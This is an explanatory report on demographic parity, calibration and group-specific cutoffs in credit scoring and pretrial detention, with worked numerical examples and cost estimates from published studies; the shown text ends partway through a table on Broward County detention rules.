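# Base rates, demographic parity and the use of sensitive attributes in credit and risk decisions

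## Scores, cutoffs, base rates and demographic parity

Banks, employers and courts often use scores to rank people by the estimated chance of some outcome, such as a borrower repaying, a job applicant performing well, or a defendant committing a crime if released. The institution usually picks a cutoff and treats people above it differently from people below it. Average scores often differ between racial, sex or age groups, and a single cutoff then leads to different approval rates. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, means that approval rates are equal across groups. When scores differ between groups, a lender can generally achieve parity only by taking group membership into account. Statisticians, economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a lender should do that.

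Sensitive attributes are traits whose use in decisions is legally or morally contested, such as race, sex and age. Lawyers call them protected characteristics. A rule is group-aware if it uses a sensitive attribute as an input to each decision, for instance by setting different cutoffs for men and women, and group-blind if it does not.

### From a score to a decision

The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes how modellers ordinarily build credit scores for consumer lending. It is a chapter, written in 2007, of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners. A modeller collects a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, plus about 750 rejected applications, and looks for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad, such as payment history, current debt and time with the same employer. The law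 forbids using race. Each characteristic earns points, and the total is the score. FICO scores, the best-known American kind, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk.

A score of 700 ranks one applicant above another with 650, but it is not yet a probability. To get one, the lender looks up how often past borrowers with that score defaulted. If the published chart predicts one bad account in 20 at some score and the bank is seeing five in 20, the bank has to correct the chart, and the FDIC's word for this correction is calibration. Writers on fairness use the same word for a property of the finished score. A score is calibrated when people given the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome, whatever their group, and that rate equals the score. Among applicants with a score of 85 per cent, 85 in 100 repay, in every group. In symbols, with Y = 1 for repayment,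 S for the score and A for the group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses a looser definition of calibration, which requires only that the outcome rate at each score be the same across groups, whether or not that rate equals the score.

Lowering the cutoff brings in more revenue and more losses, and the lender looks for the point where the added revenue no longer covers the added losses. Suppose a repaid loan earns G and a default loses L. A loan to someone whose chance of repaying is p then earns pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when p is above L/(G + L). If G is 1 and L is 4, the break-even chance is 80 per cent.

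That is close to a figure from real data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) report in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a FICO score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, corresponds to an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. The two figures are close partly because the paper counts a default on any account the person holds. On a single new loan, the default rate at that score is only about 2 per cent.

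Courts can use the same arithmetic. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's version, a judge should detain a defendant when the chance of a crime exceeds the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs, the judge should detain people whose risk is 50 per cent or more. Neither formula refers to a group, so a lender who trusts the score and cares only about profit will use one cutoff for everyone.

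### Base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. In lending, that is the share who would repay. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. They found that by age 30, 73 per cent of Black individuals had fallen at least 90 days behind on some obligation in the previous four years, against 50 per cent of Hispanic, 36 per cent of White and 20 per cent of Asian individuals. The groups' average credit scores in 2020 were 621, 670, 719 and 746 respectively.

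The most common source of these delinquencies was unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills, followed by medical debt, so these are not default rates on bank loans. A lender who chose to predict a different outcome would get different base rates and perhaps a different gap.

A calibrated score's average in a group must equal the group's base rate. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows that if 85 per cent of the people with a score of 85 per cent repay, and likewise at every other score, the average score must equal the share of people who repay. A calibrated score therefore cannot have the same average in groups with different base rates, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out. A gap in average scores does not prove that the score is faulty or that it is sound, and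 it does not explain why the base rates differ.

Real credit scores are only roughly calibrated. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61 per cent of Black individuals fell seriously behind in the next four years, compared with 47 per cent of White and 39 per cent of Asian individuals. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) had found a gap in the same direction in 301,536 credit records from 2003 and 2004, although higher scores went with fewer defaults within every group. The scores therefore understated the difference in repayment between groups. The company behind one of the scores disagreed in 2022, but it had inferred people's race from their zip codes, and Bakker and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to that method.

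### One cutoff, two groups

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for a loan, and a perfectly calibrated score sorts them into four bands. As before, a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 4.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Average result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 200 | +0.75 |
| 85% | 300 | 200 | +0.25 |
| 70% | 200 | 300 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 100 | 300 | −1.50 |
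| Would repay, all bands | 825 | 720 | |

The base rates are 82.5 per cent for A and 72 per cent for B. The groups differ only in how many people they have in each band. Both have people in every band, and B has 200 applicants as safe as anyone in A.

A lender with a single cutoff at the break-even chance of 80 per cent approves the top two bands and refuses the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
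| Approved, repay | 635 | 360 |
| Approved, default | 65 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 190 | 360 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 110 | 240 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 77% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 37% | 14% |
| Profit | 375 | 200 |

Total profit is 575 units, the most that any choice among these bands can earn, but the outcome fails three well-known measures of equality.

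Demographic parity compares approval rates and ignores who would have repaid. With D = 1 for approval, it requires P(D = 1 | A = a) to be the same for every group. Here the approval rate is 70 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) lists several reasons for wanting parity anyway, including that the recorded outcome may be mismeasured for one group or that the difference in outcomes may itself result from injustice.

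Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity, which requires that, among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share in each group. This share is the true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a). In the example, 635 of A's 825 good borrowers get a loan (77 per cent), compared with 360 of B's 720 (50 per cent). B's rate is perhaps the most uncomfortable number in the table, because the 360 good borrowers refused in B would have repaid, and the lender refused them because the score does not distinguish them from the others in their band.

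Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues define in the same paper, is stricter because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). The lender approves 65 of the 175 would-be defaulters in group A (37 per cent) and 40 of the 280 in group B (14 per cent), so people who would default are also more likely to get a loan if they belong to A. Whenever base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates across groups unless it predicts perfectly.

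Only the first of these measures is easy to check. A bank knows whom it approved, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate both error rates. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in courts, where nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### What "false positive" means

Introductions define the false positive rate differently. Here it always means the share of actual defaulters who are approved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines it as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by everyone predicted to have it, which is usually called the false discovery rate. In the example, this is the share of approved borrowers who default, which is 65 of 700 in A (9.3 per cent) and 40 of 400 in B (10 per cent). Under this second definition, the gap of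 37 to 14 per cent almost disappears and changes direction. The small gap that remains arises because A's approved borrowers are more concentrated in the top band. Benger and Ligett note that even a perfectly calibrated score does not generally give groups equal false discovery rates once someone applies a cutoff.

The terms are also easy to misread in criminal justice, where "positive" marks the bad outcome. The score estimates the chance of a new offence, a positive decision means detention, and a false positive is a person held who would not have offended. The statistics work the same way in lending and criminal justice. In a calculation with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate at every cutoff applied to both groups. In lending, a high false positive rate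 means that many of a group's bad risks get money, although a loan they cannot repay may well hurt them later. Before a trial, it means that many members of the group who would not have offended are jailed.

A very bad score can still be calibrated. Suppose the lender in the example ignored the four bands and gave each applicant their group's base rate as a score. Everyone in A would score 82.5 per cent and everyone in B 72 per cent. These scores are calibrated, but with a cutoff of 80 per cent the lender would approve everyone in A and reject everyone in B, including the 200 applicants in B who have a 95 per cent chance of repaying. Profit would drop from 575 units to 125. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank could base its score on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, and the score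 could still be calibrated.

### Predicting and correcting

A decision-maker can use a sensitive attribute for two different purposes. Predictive use means using it to estimate an individual's outcome more accurately. For example, in many places women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the risk for women. Corrective use means using the attribute to change how scores are turned into decisions, in order to shrink a gap between groups. For example, a lender might accept applicants from group B who have a 70 per cent chance of repaying, but refuse applicants from group A with the same chance.

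In the worked example, only corrective use is possible. The score is already calibrated for each group, so knowing the group as well adds nothing to the estimate. With real scores, corrective use is harder to distinguish from using the group to improve the estimate, since both can take the form of group-specific cutoffs. The two uses can also move the cutoffs in opposite directions. If Black borrowers with a score of 650 fall behind more often than White borrowers with the same score, a lender who wants equal risk at the cutoff would require a higher score from Black applicants, and the approval gap would grow. One of the hypothetical lenders in Hardt, Price and Srebro's study does this, choosing for each racial group the score at which 82 per cent do not default. A lender seeking demographic parity would move the cutoffs the other way.

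American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. Disparate impact does not require intent, as the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) explains. A sex-specific risk score and a race-specific cutoff both take the characteristic as an input, so either can raise a question of disparate treatment, even though the score is predictive and the cutoff is corrective.

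The single cutoff in the example raises the other question, because it is neutral on its face but approves 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. That gap alone would not settle a case. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims over housing, but the majority warned against liability based solely on a statistical disparity. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson's *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) reports that in credit cases higher courts have generally expected a comparison of qualified applicants, which is closer in spirit to equal opportunity than to demographic parity. A rule in force since July 21, 2026 has removed disparate impact from the federal regulation on equal credit opportunity, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation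 B* (2026).

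## Why demographic parity requires group-specific cutoffs when scores differ

With a cutoff of 80 per cent, the lender in the worked example approves 70 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Moving the cutoff does not close the gap, because a larger share of A than of B clears every cutoff except one so low that everybody passes.

| Lowest band approved | Share of A approved | Share of B approved | Gap |
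|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 85% | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

### From base rates to approval rates

When base rates differ, a calibrated score has a different average in each group, so its distribution must differ between groups too. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the distributions must also differ under the looser definition of calibration that Corbett-Davies and Goel use.

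The base rates also determine how large the approval gap is on average. The mean of a score between 0 and 1 equals the share of people above a cutoff t, added up over all values of t. Subtracting one group from the other gives

base rate of A − base rate of B = ∫₀¹ [P(S > t | A) − P(S > t | B)] dt

In the example, the gap is 20 points for cutoffs between 50 and 70 per cent, 30 points between 70 and 85, 20 points between 85 and 95, and zero elsewhere. Its average over all cutoffs from 0 to 100 per cent is 10.5 points, which equals the difference between the base rates of 82.5 and 72 per cent.

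Here the gap never changes sign, though in principle it could be positive at some cutoffs and negative at others. Economists call this pattern first-order stochastic dominance. It allows a stronger conclusion that covers lotteries as well as cutoffs.

Let p50, p70, p85 and p95 be the chances that a group-blind lender approves someone in each band, and suppose that a higher score never lowers the chance. Everyone then has at least the chance p50. The 90 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B who are above the bottom band get an extra p70 − p50, and so on up the bands. The difference between the two approval rates is therefore

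0.2 (p70 − p50) + 0.3 (p85 − p70) + 0.2 (p95 − p85)

No bracket is negative, so A's approval rate is higher unless all three brackets are zero. If they are, every applicant has the same chance of approval whatever their score, so the lender can only approve everybody, approve nobody or hold a lottery.

Approving applicants by lottery would lose money on average, since lending to all 2,000 would lose 275 units. The other way to reach parity without group-specific cutoffs is to let a higher score reduce an applicant's chance of approval. If the lender approves only the two middle bands, 500 people in each group get a loan, but the lender turns away the 600 safest applicants and loses 125 units.

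With these numbers, no group-blind rule that achieves parity makes a profit, so the lender does best by lending to nobody. The 95 per cent band contains 200 more people from A than from B, and the lender has to offset them by approving people from the two lower bands, where B is more numerous. Approving the 95 per cent band earns 2.25 units for each extra person from A, but offsetting that person loses at least 2.50 units, the figure for the 70 per cent band. If a repaid loan earned a tenth more, the most profitable group-blind rule that achieves parity would approve everyone in the 70 per cent band and half of the 95 per cent band, chosen by lot.

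Ray and Sethi (2009), in *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, prove a general version for colleges that want to admit more students from a lower-scoring group but may not consider race. Under a mild technical condition, the blind rule that meets this goal with the highest average score must reject some applicants while admitting lower-scoring members of the same group. In their numerical example, 40 per cent of applicants are black, the college admits a quarter of all applicants, and admission by score alone would give black students 1 per cent of the places. The college wants 20 per cent, half of what parity would require. With separate cutoffs of 0.81 for black applicants and 1.90 for the rest, it reaches that target with an average score of 2.13. The best blind rule admits everyone above 1.94 and everyone between 0.07 and 0.30, rejects those in between, and yields an average of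 1.87.

An admissions office might find that rule impossible to defend. Chan and Eyster (2000), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?*, had already concluded that an office barred from using group identity would randomise admissions instead, and so select less well within each group. In Ray and Sethi's example, a college that never lets a higher score reduce an applicant's chance of admission has to admit applicants scoring between −0.92 and 2.13 with a probability of 14 per cent, and the average score of its admitted students drops to 1.75. Ignoring group identity also widens the score gap between admitted black and white students. Admitted black students average 1.16 under separate cutoffs and 0.23 under the best blind rule, while the white average hardly changes.

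### Exceptions

The argument holds only if A's scores are higher throughout. Suppose a group C has 600 people in the top band, 100 in the second, none in the third and 300 in the last. Its base rate is 80.5 per cent, lower than A's, but a cutoff of 80 per cent approves exactly 70 per cent of both groups. The approval rates match only because the two distributions happen to cross at that cutoff, and a change in interest rates could end this parity by moving the lender's break-even chance. If that chance rose to 90 per cent, the lender would approve 60 per cent of C and 40 per cent of A. If it fell to 60 per cent, the lender would approve 70 per cent of C and 90 per cent of A.

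Equal base rates do not guarantee parity either. If the lender knows nothing about the members of a group D except that 82.5 per cent of them repay, it gives each of them a score of 82.5 per cent. It then approves all of D but only 70 per cent of A, which has the same base rate. With a cutoff of 84 per cent, it would approve nobody in D. When the lender has less information about one group, that group's scores bunch around the group's average, which helps its members if the cutoff is below that average and hurts them if it is above.

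### The best rule under parity

Many group-aware rules satisfy parity. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked which of them is best, taking the detention of defendants before trial as their case. Let Y be 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime when released, d(X) the probability that a judge detains someone with characteristics X, and c the cost of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. They call the following quantity immediate utility:

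u(d, c) = E[Y·d(X) − c·d(X)] = E[d(X)·(p(X) − c)]

Here p(X) is the chance of a crime given the characteristics. In the second form, detaining a person adds p − c, so a judge under no constraint would again use a single cutoff, at c. The lender's profit has the same form, with repayment in place of crime. A loan in the example earns 5 × (p − 0.8) on average.

Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the best rule under parity uses a separate cutoff on p for each group. Parity means that the judge detains the same proportion of every group, say 40 per cent. Once that proportion is fixed, so is the total cost of detention, and the judge can only choose whom to detain within each group. Replacing a low-risk detainee with a higher-risk member of the same group prevents more crime without changing the detention rates. The judge should therefore detain the riskiest 40 per cent of each group. If the groups'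 risks are distributed differently, the cutoff for the riskiest 40 per cent differs between them.

A lender could also satisfy parity by approving group B's weakest applicants, a practice that researchers call cherry-picking. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, point out that, by the theorem, a decision-maker who maximises immediate utility under parity has no reason to do this. They prove, however, that for a wide range of other fairness criteria and performance measures, the best rule may require passing over better candidates for worse ones from the same group.

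The theorem assumes that no two people are tied at a cutoff, which does not hold for the four bands. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, drop that assumption and show that the decision-maker then has to choose at random among the people exactly at the cutoff. They also allow approximate parity. If the lender tolerates a gap of, say, five points, the best cutoffs still differ by group but are closer together. Two other assumptions matter more in practice. The theorem considers only immediate utility, which leaves out any later effects on the people concerned, and it assumes that the decision-maker knows each person's group.

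Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a proposal that converts each score to a percentile within the person's own group, then applies a single cutoff to give equal rates. This is equivalent to using group-specific cutoffs on the original scores, and the conversion requires knowing each person's group.

### Two routes to parity

The theorem does not determine what the common approval rate should be. In the example, the lender can lower B's cutoff until it approves 70 per cent of both groups, or raise A's until it approves 40 per cent of both.

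| | One cutoff | Lower B's cutoff | Raise A's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 700 | 700 | 400 |
| Approved in B | 400 | 700 | 400 |
| True positive rate in A | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| True positive rate in B | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| Defaults, both groups | 105 | 195 | 60 |
| Profit | 575 | 425 | 500 |

Lowering B's cutoff gives 300 more members of B a loan, of whom 210 repay and 90 default, and costs the lender 150 units. Raising A's cutoff costs only 75, because the 300 people it excludes were barely profitable. Of those 300, 255 would have repaid, and nobody in B gains anything. Philosophers who object to "levelling down" have cases like this in mind. A lender told only to equalise approval rates, and otherwise maximising profit, will raise A's cutoff.

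Approval rates between 40 and 70 per cent do not help, because each step up from 40 lowers the lender's expected profit. It adds one applicant from A with an 85 per cent chance of repaying, who earns the lender 0.25 units on average, and one from B with a 70 per cent chance, who loses the lender 0.50.

The result depends on the two groups being the same size. If A had three times as many applicants as B, raising A's cutoff would cost 225 units and lowering B's would still cost 150, so the lender would prefer to lend more to B. The two costs are equal when A is twice as large as B. Group size matters in general under Zeng and colleagues' formula, which shifts each group's cutoff in inverse proportion to the group's share of the population. When the lower-scoring group is a small minority, its cutoff therefore moves more, and parity is more likely to mean extra loans for its members.

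### How many errors parity forces

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, measure the cost of parity in wrong predictions instead of profit. Count as an error every approved person who would default and every refused person who would repay. If a rule satisfies parity, they prove, then

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|

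If 82.5 per cent of a group would repay and the lender approves 70 per cent of the group, it must wrongly reject at least 12.5 per cent of the group, even if everyone it approves would repay. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its approval rate and its base rate, the share who would repay. Demographic parity gives both groups the same approval rate, so the differences between that rate and the two base rates must add up to at least the gap between the base rates. At least one group's error rate is therefore half that gap or more.

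In the example, the bound is 10.5 points, which is a weak constraint. Under the single cutoff, the error rates are 25.5 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B, a total of 65.5 points. Lowering B's cutoff to achieve parity reduces the total to 53.5. Errors fall while losses rise because the lender counts a default as four times as bad as a missed good loan, whereas Zhao and Gordon's measure weights the two equally. A lender who wanted only to minimise the number of errors could do no better than approve everyone, which satisfies parity without reducing accuracy.

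The bound is more informative when the gap is wide and the outcome is easy to predict. In the American credit records described earlier, the delinquency rates of Black and White individuals by age 30 were 37 points apart. If a predictor of that outcome labelled the same share of both groups as delinquent, its error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 37 points, even if the data otherwise allowed perfect prediction. For a mediocre score whose error rates already add up to more than that, the bound doesn't show how much error parity would add.

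### Training with the group, deciding without it

The group-blind rules considered so far use only the score. A real model uses many characteristics, some of them correlated with group membership, so it has more scope to narrow gaps in approval rates without using group membership itself. Computer scientists have designed training methods that use the sensitive attribute to push approval rates together while fitting the model, but produce a model that does not take the attribute as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes. Their appeal is legal, because the designers hoped to reduce disparate impact without committing disparate treatment.

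Lipton and colleagues prove that such a model is never more accurate than group-specific cutoffs with the same approval rates, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. The swap argument applies here too, because group-specific cutoffs select the most promising people in each group, and any other selection with the same numbers must replace some of them with less promising ones. The group-aware rule also has a second advantage in this comparison. It can use the attribute to predict outcomes as well as to equalize approval rates, so part of the accuracy difference in real data may come from better prediction.

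Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring with 2,000 artificial job applicants, about half of them women. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and the women averaged 5 years of it against 11 for the men. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no role in hiring. Lipton and colleagues then applied a published method of this type to bring the hiring rates together. The resulting model hired women at 105 per cent of the men's rate, but it did so by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, because their hair was short, and it hired several men with too little experience because theirs was long. Separate cutoffs for women and men would have selected the most experienced applicants in each group.

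The same thing happened as in the hair-length example when the method was applied to real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The records covered about 9,000 students. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other information, such as country and field of interest, predicted an applicant's sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the method shifted decisions towards applicants whose records resembled those of women. Of the 43 students who lost an offer, 5 were women with typically male characteristics, and many of the students who gained one were men.

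The method raised the women's admission rate from 71.4 to 77.6 per cent of the men's but could not raise it further. Group-specific cutoffs raised it to 78.3 per cent of the men's with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100 per cent with a loss of less than 1 per cent in accuracy. Lipton and colleagues tested only one such method, which relies on an approximation, so its limit is not evidence about all the others, which the theorem covers.

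### How the best group-blind rule works

Lipton and colleagues suspected that these models work by guessing the group. Menon and Williamson's *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) derived the best group-blind rule under a parity requirement, and it does contain such a guess, in the form of a cutoff that varies from person to person with their probable group. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, give the rule for exact parity. The lender should approve a person with characteristics x when

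chance of repaying ≥ c + κ·Δ(x), where Δ(x) = P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B)

The first term, c, is the ordinary cutoff. Δ is positive for people who probably belong to A and negative for people who probably belong to B, and the lender chooses the constant κ to equalize the two groups' approval rates. If the characteristics reveal the group with certainty, Δ takes only two values and the formula reduces to two cutoffs, one per group. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) likewise treats the group-aware case as the group-blind one with the inferred probability of membership fixed at 0 or 1. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) shows that the best blind rule under equal opportunity also infers the group and adjusts the cutoff by how confident the inference is.

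Suppose a river divides the town, and in each of the four bands 80 per cent of group A lives west of it and 80 per cent of group B lives east. Once the lender knows an applicant's score, the address doesn't help predict repayment. The best parity rule based on score and address approves only the top band in the west. In the east it approves the top two bands and half of the 70 per cent band, chosen at random. This rule approves 48 per cent of each group and earns a profit of 435 units. The best group-specific cutoffs earn 500, and the best blind rule using the score alone earns nothing.

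Under this rule the lender refuses 40 members of B who live in the west and have an 85 per cent chance of repaying, though all 40 would have had a loan under the original single cutoff. It approves 120 members of B in the east, who have a 70 per cent chance, and 20 members of A who live there. Divol and Gaucher prove that such reversals within a group are the normal case. When the characteristics never identify a person's group with certainty, the best blind rule avoids reversals only if the correction adds approvals without removing any, or removes them without adding any.

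Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that guessing each applicant's group and applying that group's cutoff, though simpler, generally fails to produce parity. In the river town, a lender who treated every western address as A and every eastern one as B, and lowered the eastern cutoff to the 70 per cent band, would approve 74 per cent of A and 64 per cent of B. A third of the original gap would remain because some of the guesses would be wrong.

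The address is worth 435 units to this lender even though it has no bearing on repayment. Lipton and colleagues warn that a firm that must achieve parity without using the group has an incentive to collect data that predict the group. They also argue that a model that reconstructs the group from other data deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses the group openly, although what makes a characteristic a proxy is a separate dispute.

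### Removing the group from the data

Fair representation learning tries to change the data instead of the decision rule. It transforms each person's characteristics into new features that are meant to carry no trace of the group, so that any model built on them will treat the groups alike. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show a limit of this approach. They require the features to have the same distribution in both groups overall, which gives parity, and also separately among people who would repay and among people who would default, which gives equalized odds. When base rates differ, such features carry no information about repayment.

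The proof rests on one identity. Let a and b be the base rates. Let δ be the difference between the groups' feature distributions, δ₁ the same difference among people who would repay, and δ₀ among people who would default. Let ω be the difference between repayers and defaulters within group B, which is what makes the features useful. Then

δ = a·δ₁ + (1 − a)·δ₀ + (a − b)·ω

If the first three differences are zero and a is not equal to b, ω has to be zero as well.

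This conclusion follows only if both requirements hold. Parity alone does not remove the signal, although the paper's abstract loosely suggests that removing group information always does. In the example, lowering B's cutoff equalises the approval rates, but the decisions are still informative because the lender approves 79 per cent of B's good borrowers and 46 per cent of its would-be defaulters. The error rates still differ between the groups, by 2 percentage points for good borrowers and 9 for defaulters.

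Matsui Smola and Smola also calculate the minimum inequality a useful decision must involve. They measure inequality as the gap in approval rates between groups plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. This sum must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the signal, which is the difference between the approval rates of good borrowers and defaulters in either group. If base rates differ by 10.5 points, a signal of 40 points requires about 4 points of inequality. If they differ by 37 points, as they do between Black and White Americans in the delinquency data, the same signal requires about 15. In tests on two sets of income data and one of criminal defendants, most of the existing methods for learning fair features fell well short of the limit, losing more predictive signal than was necessary to remove as much inequality as they did.

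## What group-specific cutoffs cost and whom they help

In the worked example, the lender gave up 75 of its 575 units of profit if it reached parity by raising group A's cutoff, or 150 if it lowered group B's. Researchers have made similar estimates from real credit and court records. They take people whose later conduct they can observe and calculate what a lender or a judge would have gained or lost with different cutoffs.

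### The 2003 credit scores

The best-known estimate comes from Hardt and colleagues. They used the Federal Reserve's sample of 301,536 credit records, with TransUnion scores from 2003 for Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers. They defined a defaulter as anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. Their imaginary lender breaks even on people with an 82 per cent chance of repaying, so one default cancels the gain from about four and a half repaid loans. They found the most profitable cutoffs under five rules.

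| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Loss compared with one cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit, cutoffs may differ by race | 100% | none |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 19.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 29.7% |

These scores are not perfectly calibrated, so each racial group has its own break-even score, and the most profitable rule sets each group's cutoff there. This is a predictive use of race, and its gain over a race-blind rule is only 0.7 per cent of the maximum profit. Hardt and colleagues note that a lender whose other data reveal race could reach the same result without asking applicants their race.

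The last three rules are corrective, and parity costs more than four times as much as equal opportunity. Parity has to offset the whole difference in approval rates, including the part that comes from one group's higher default rate. It also goes further than equal opportunity requires. With one cutoff, black borrowers who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers who would repay, and parity reverses that order. The same thing happens to a lesser degree in the worked example, where lowering B's cutoff to reach parity leaves B with the slightly higher true positive rate.

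Equalized odds is expensive for a different reason. The scores predict default best for white borrowers, but a lender that must equalize both error rates can't use that extra accuracy. It sets two cutoffs for each group and approves some of the people between them at random, which makes its decisions as inaccurate for every group as they are for the group whose defaults the scores predict worst. It also lends more cautiously, so good borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan, and it is hard to see whom the rule helps.

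Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity puts the cost of a poor score on the lender, who can pay for better data, instead of on the good borrowers whom the score fails to identify. This does give the lender a reason to improve the score, but there may be a cheaper way to comply. In the worked example, lowering B's cutoff until the true positive rates match costs the lender 139 units. Matching them by refusing most of A's second band costs only 65, but no additional borrowers in B get loans.

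### Lower-income neighbourhoods

Meursault, Moulton and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia ruled out that second method in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (2022). They grouped people by where they live and lowered the cutoff only in poorer areas, defined as those with a median income below 80 per cent of the figure for the surrounding metropolitan area. Using a hundredth of a national panel of credit records from 2000 to 2021, they trained models to predict serious default within two years and tested them on later periods. They measured profit as the number of good loans minus four times the number of defaults.

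Using a model trained on records from 2014 and 2015 and a single cutoff, the lender approved 91 per cent of good borrowers in the better-off areas and 85 per cent in the poorer ones. The model had no information about addresses, but it predicted less well in the poorer areas, where default was also more common. Closing the gap cost about 0.6 per cent of simulated profit over all the test years.

That is about a tenth of the cost of equal opportunity in the 2003 scores. One likely reason is that Meursault and colleagues left out everyone who was already 90 days behind, as builders of credit models usually do. This exclusion narrowed the gap in default rates between poorer areas and elsewhere from 14.4 percentage points (33.8 against 19.4 per cent) to 6.2 (14.0 against 7.8 per cent). The groups were also different, and a cost estimated for neighbourhoods can't be used as an estimate for races.

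The change helped many residents of the poorer areas and hurt some. Out of every 100, the number who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6 to 68.2, and the number who would get one and default rose from 2.3 to 4.1. About one in six of the additional borrowers would default. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a summary for the public, notes that default can lead to debt collection, court action and a lower credit score.

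These figures do not fit the reported loss of profit. If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, 9.6 more good loans and 1.8 more defaults per 100 residents would increase the lender's profit by the earnings from 2.4 good loans. The paper does not reconcile the two results. The safest reading is that the cost was small and possibly zero.

Meursault and colleagues recommend that lenders introduce separate cutoffs together with a better model. On a scale where the highest profit is 1,000, an older model type with one cutoff earned just under 990 and left a gap of 7 points between the areas' true positive rates. A newer machine-learning model with separate cutoffs earned just under 995 and left no gap. The higher profit might make the change easier for a bank to accept, but the separate cutoffs still reduce profit, because the newer model with one cutoff would have earned the full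 1,000.

Their profit measure leaves out interest rates and loan sizes. It also assumes that people who were late on their actual debts would have been late on the imaginary loan, and that those who kept up would have repaid it.

### Detention before trial

When a judge decides whom to hold before trial, much of the harm from requiring parity falls on the public. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this harm using data on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their model predicted a defendant's risk of being arrested for a violent crime within two years from age, sex, prior convictions and an existing commercial score, but not race. Adding race did not improve the predictions, so there was no predictive reason to include it.

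They then supposed that judges would detain 30 per cent of all defendants. Detaining everyone above a single risk cutoff would mean detaining 40 per cent of the black defendants and 18 per cent of the white ones. Three other rules kept the total at 30 per cent but narrowed the racial differences in various ways.

| What the judge equalizes between black and white defendants | Detainees who would go free under one cutoff | Increase in violent crime |
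|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with a similar number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

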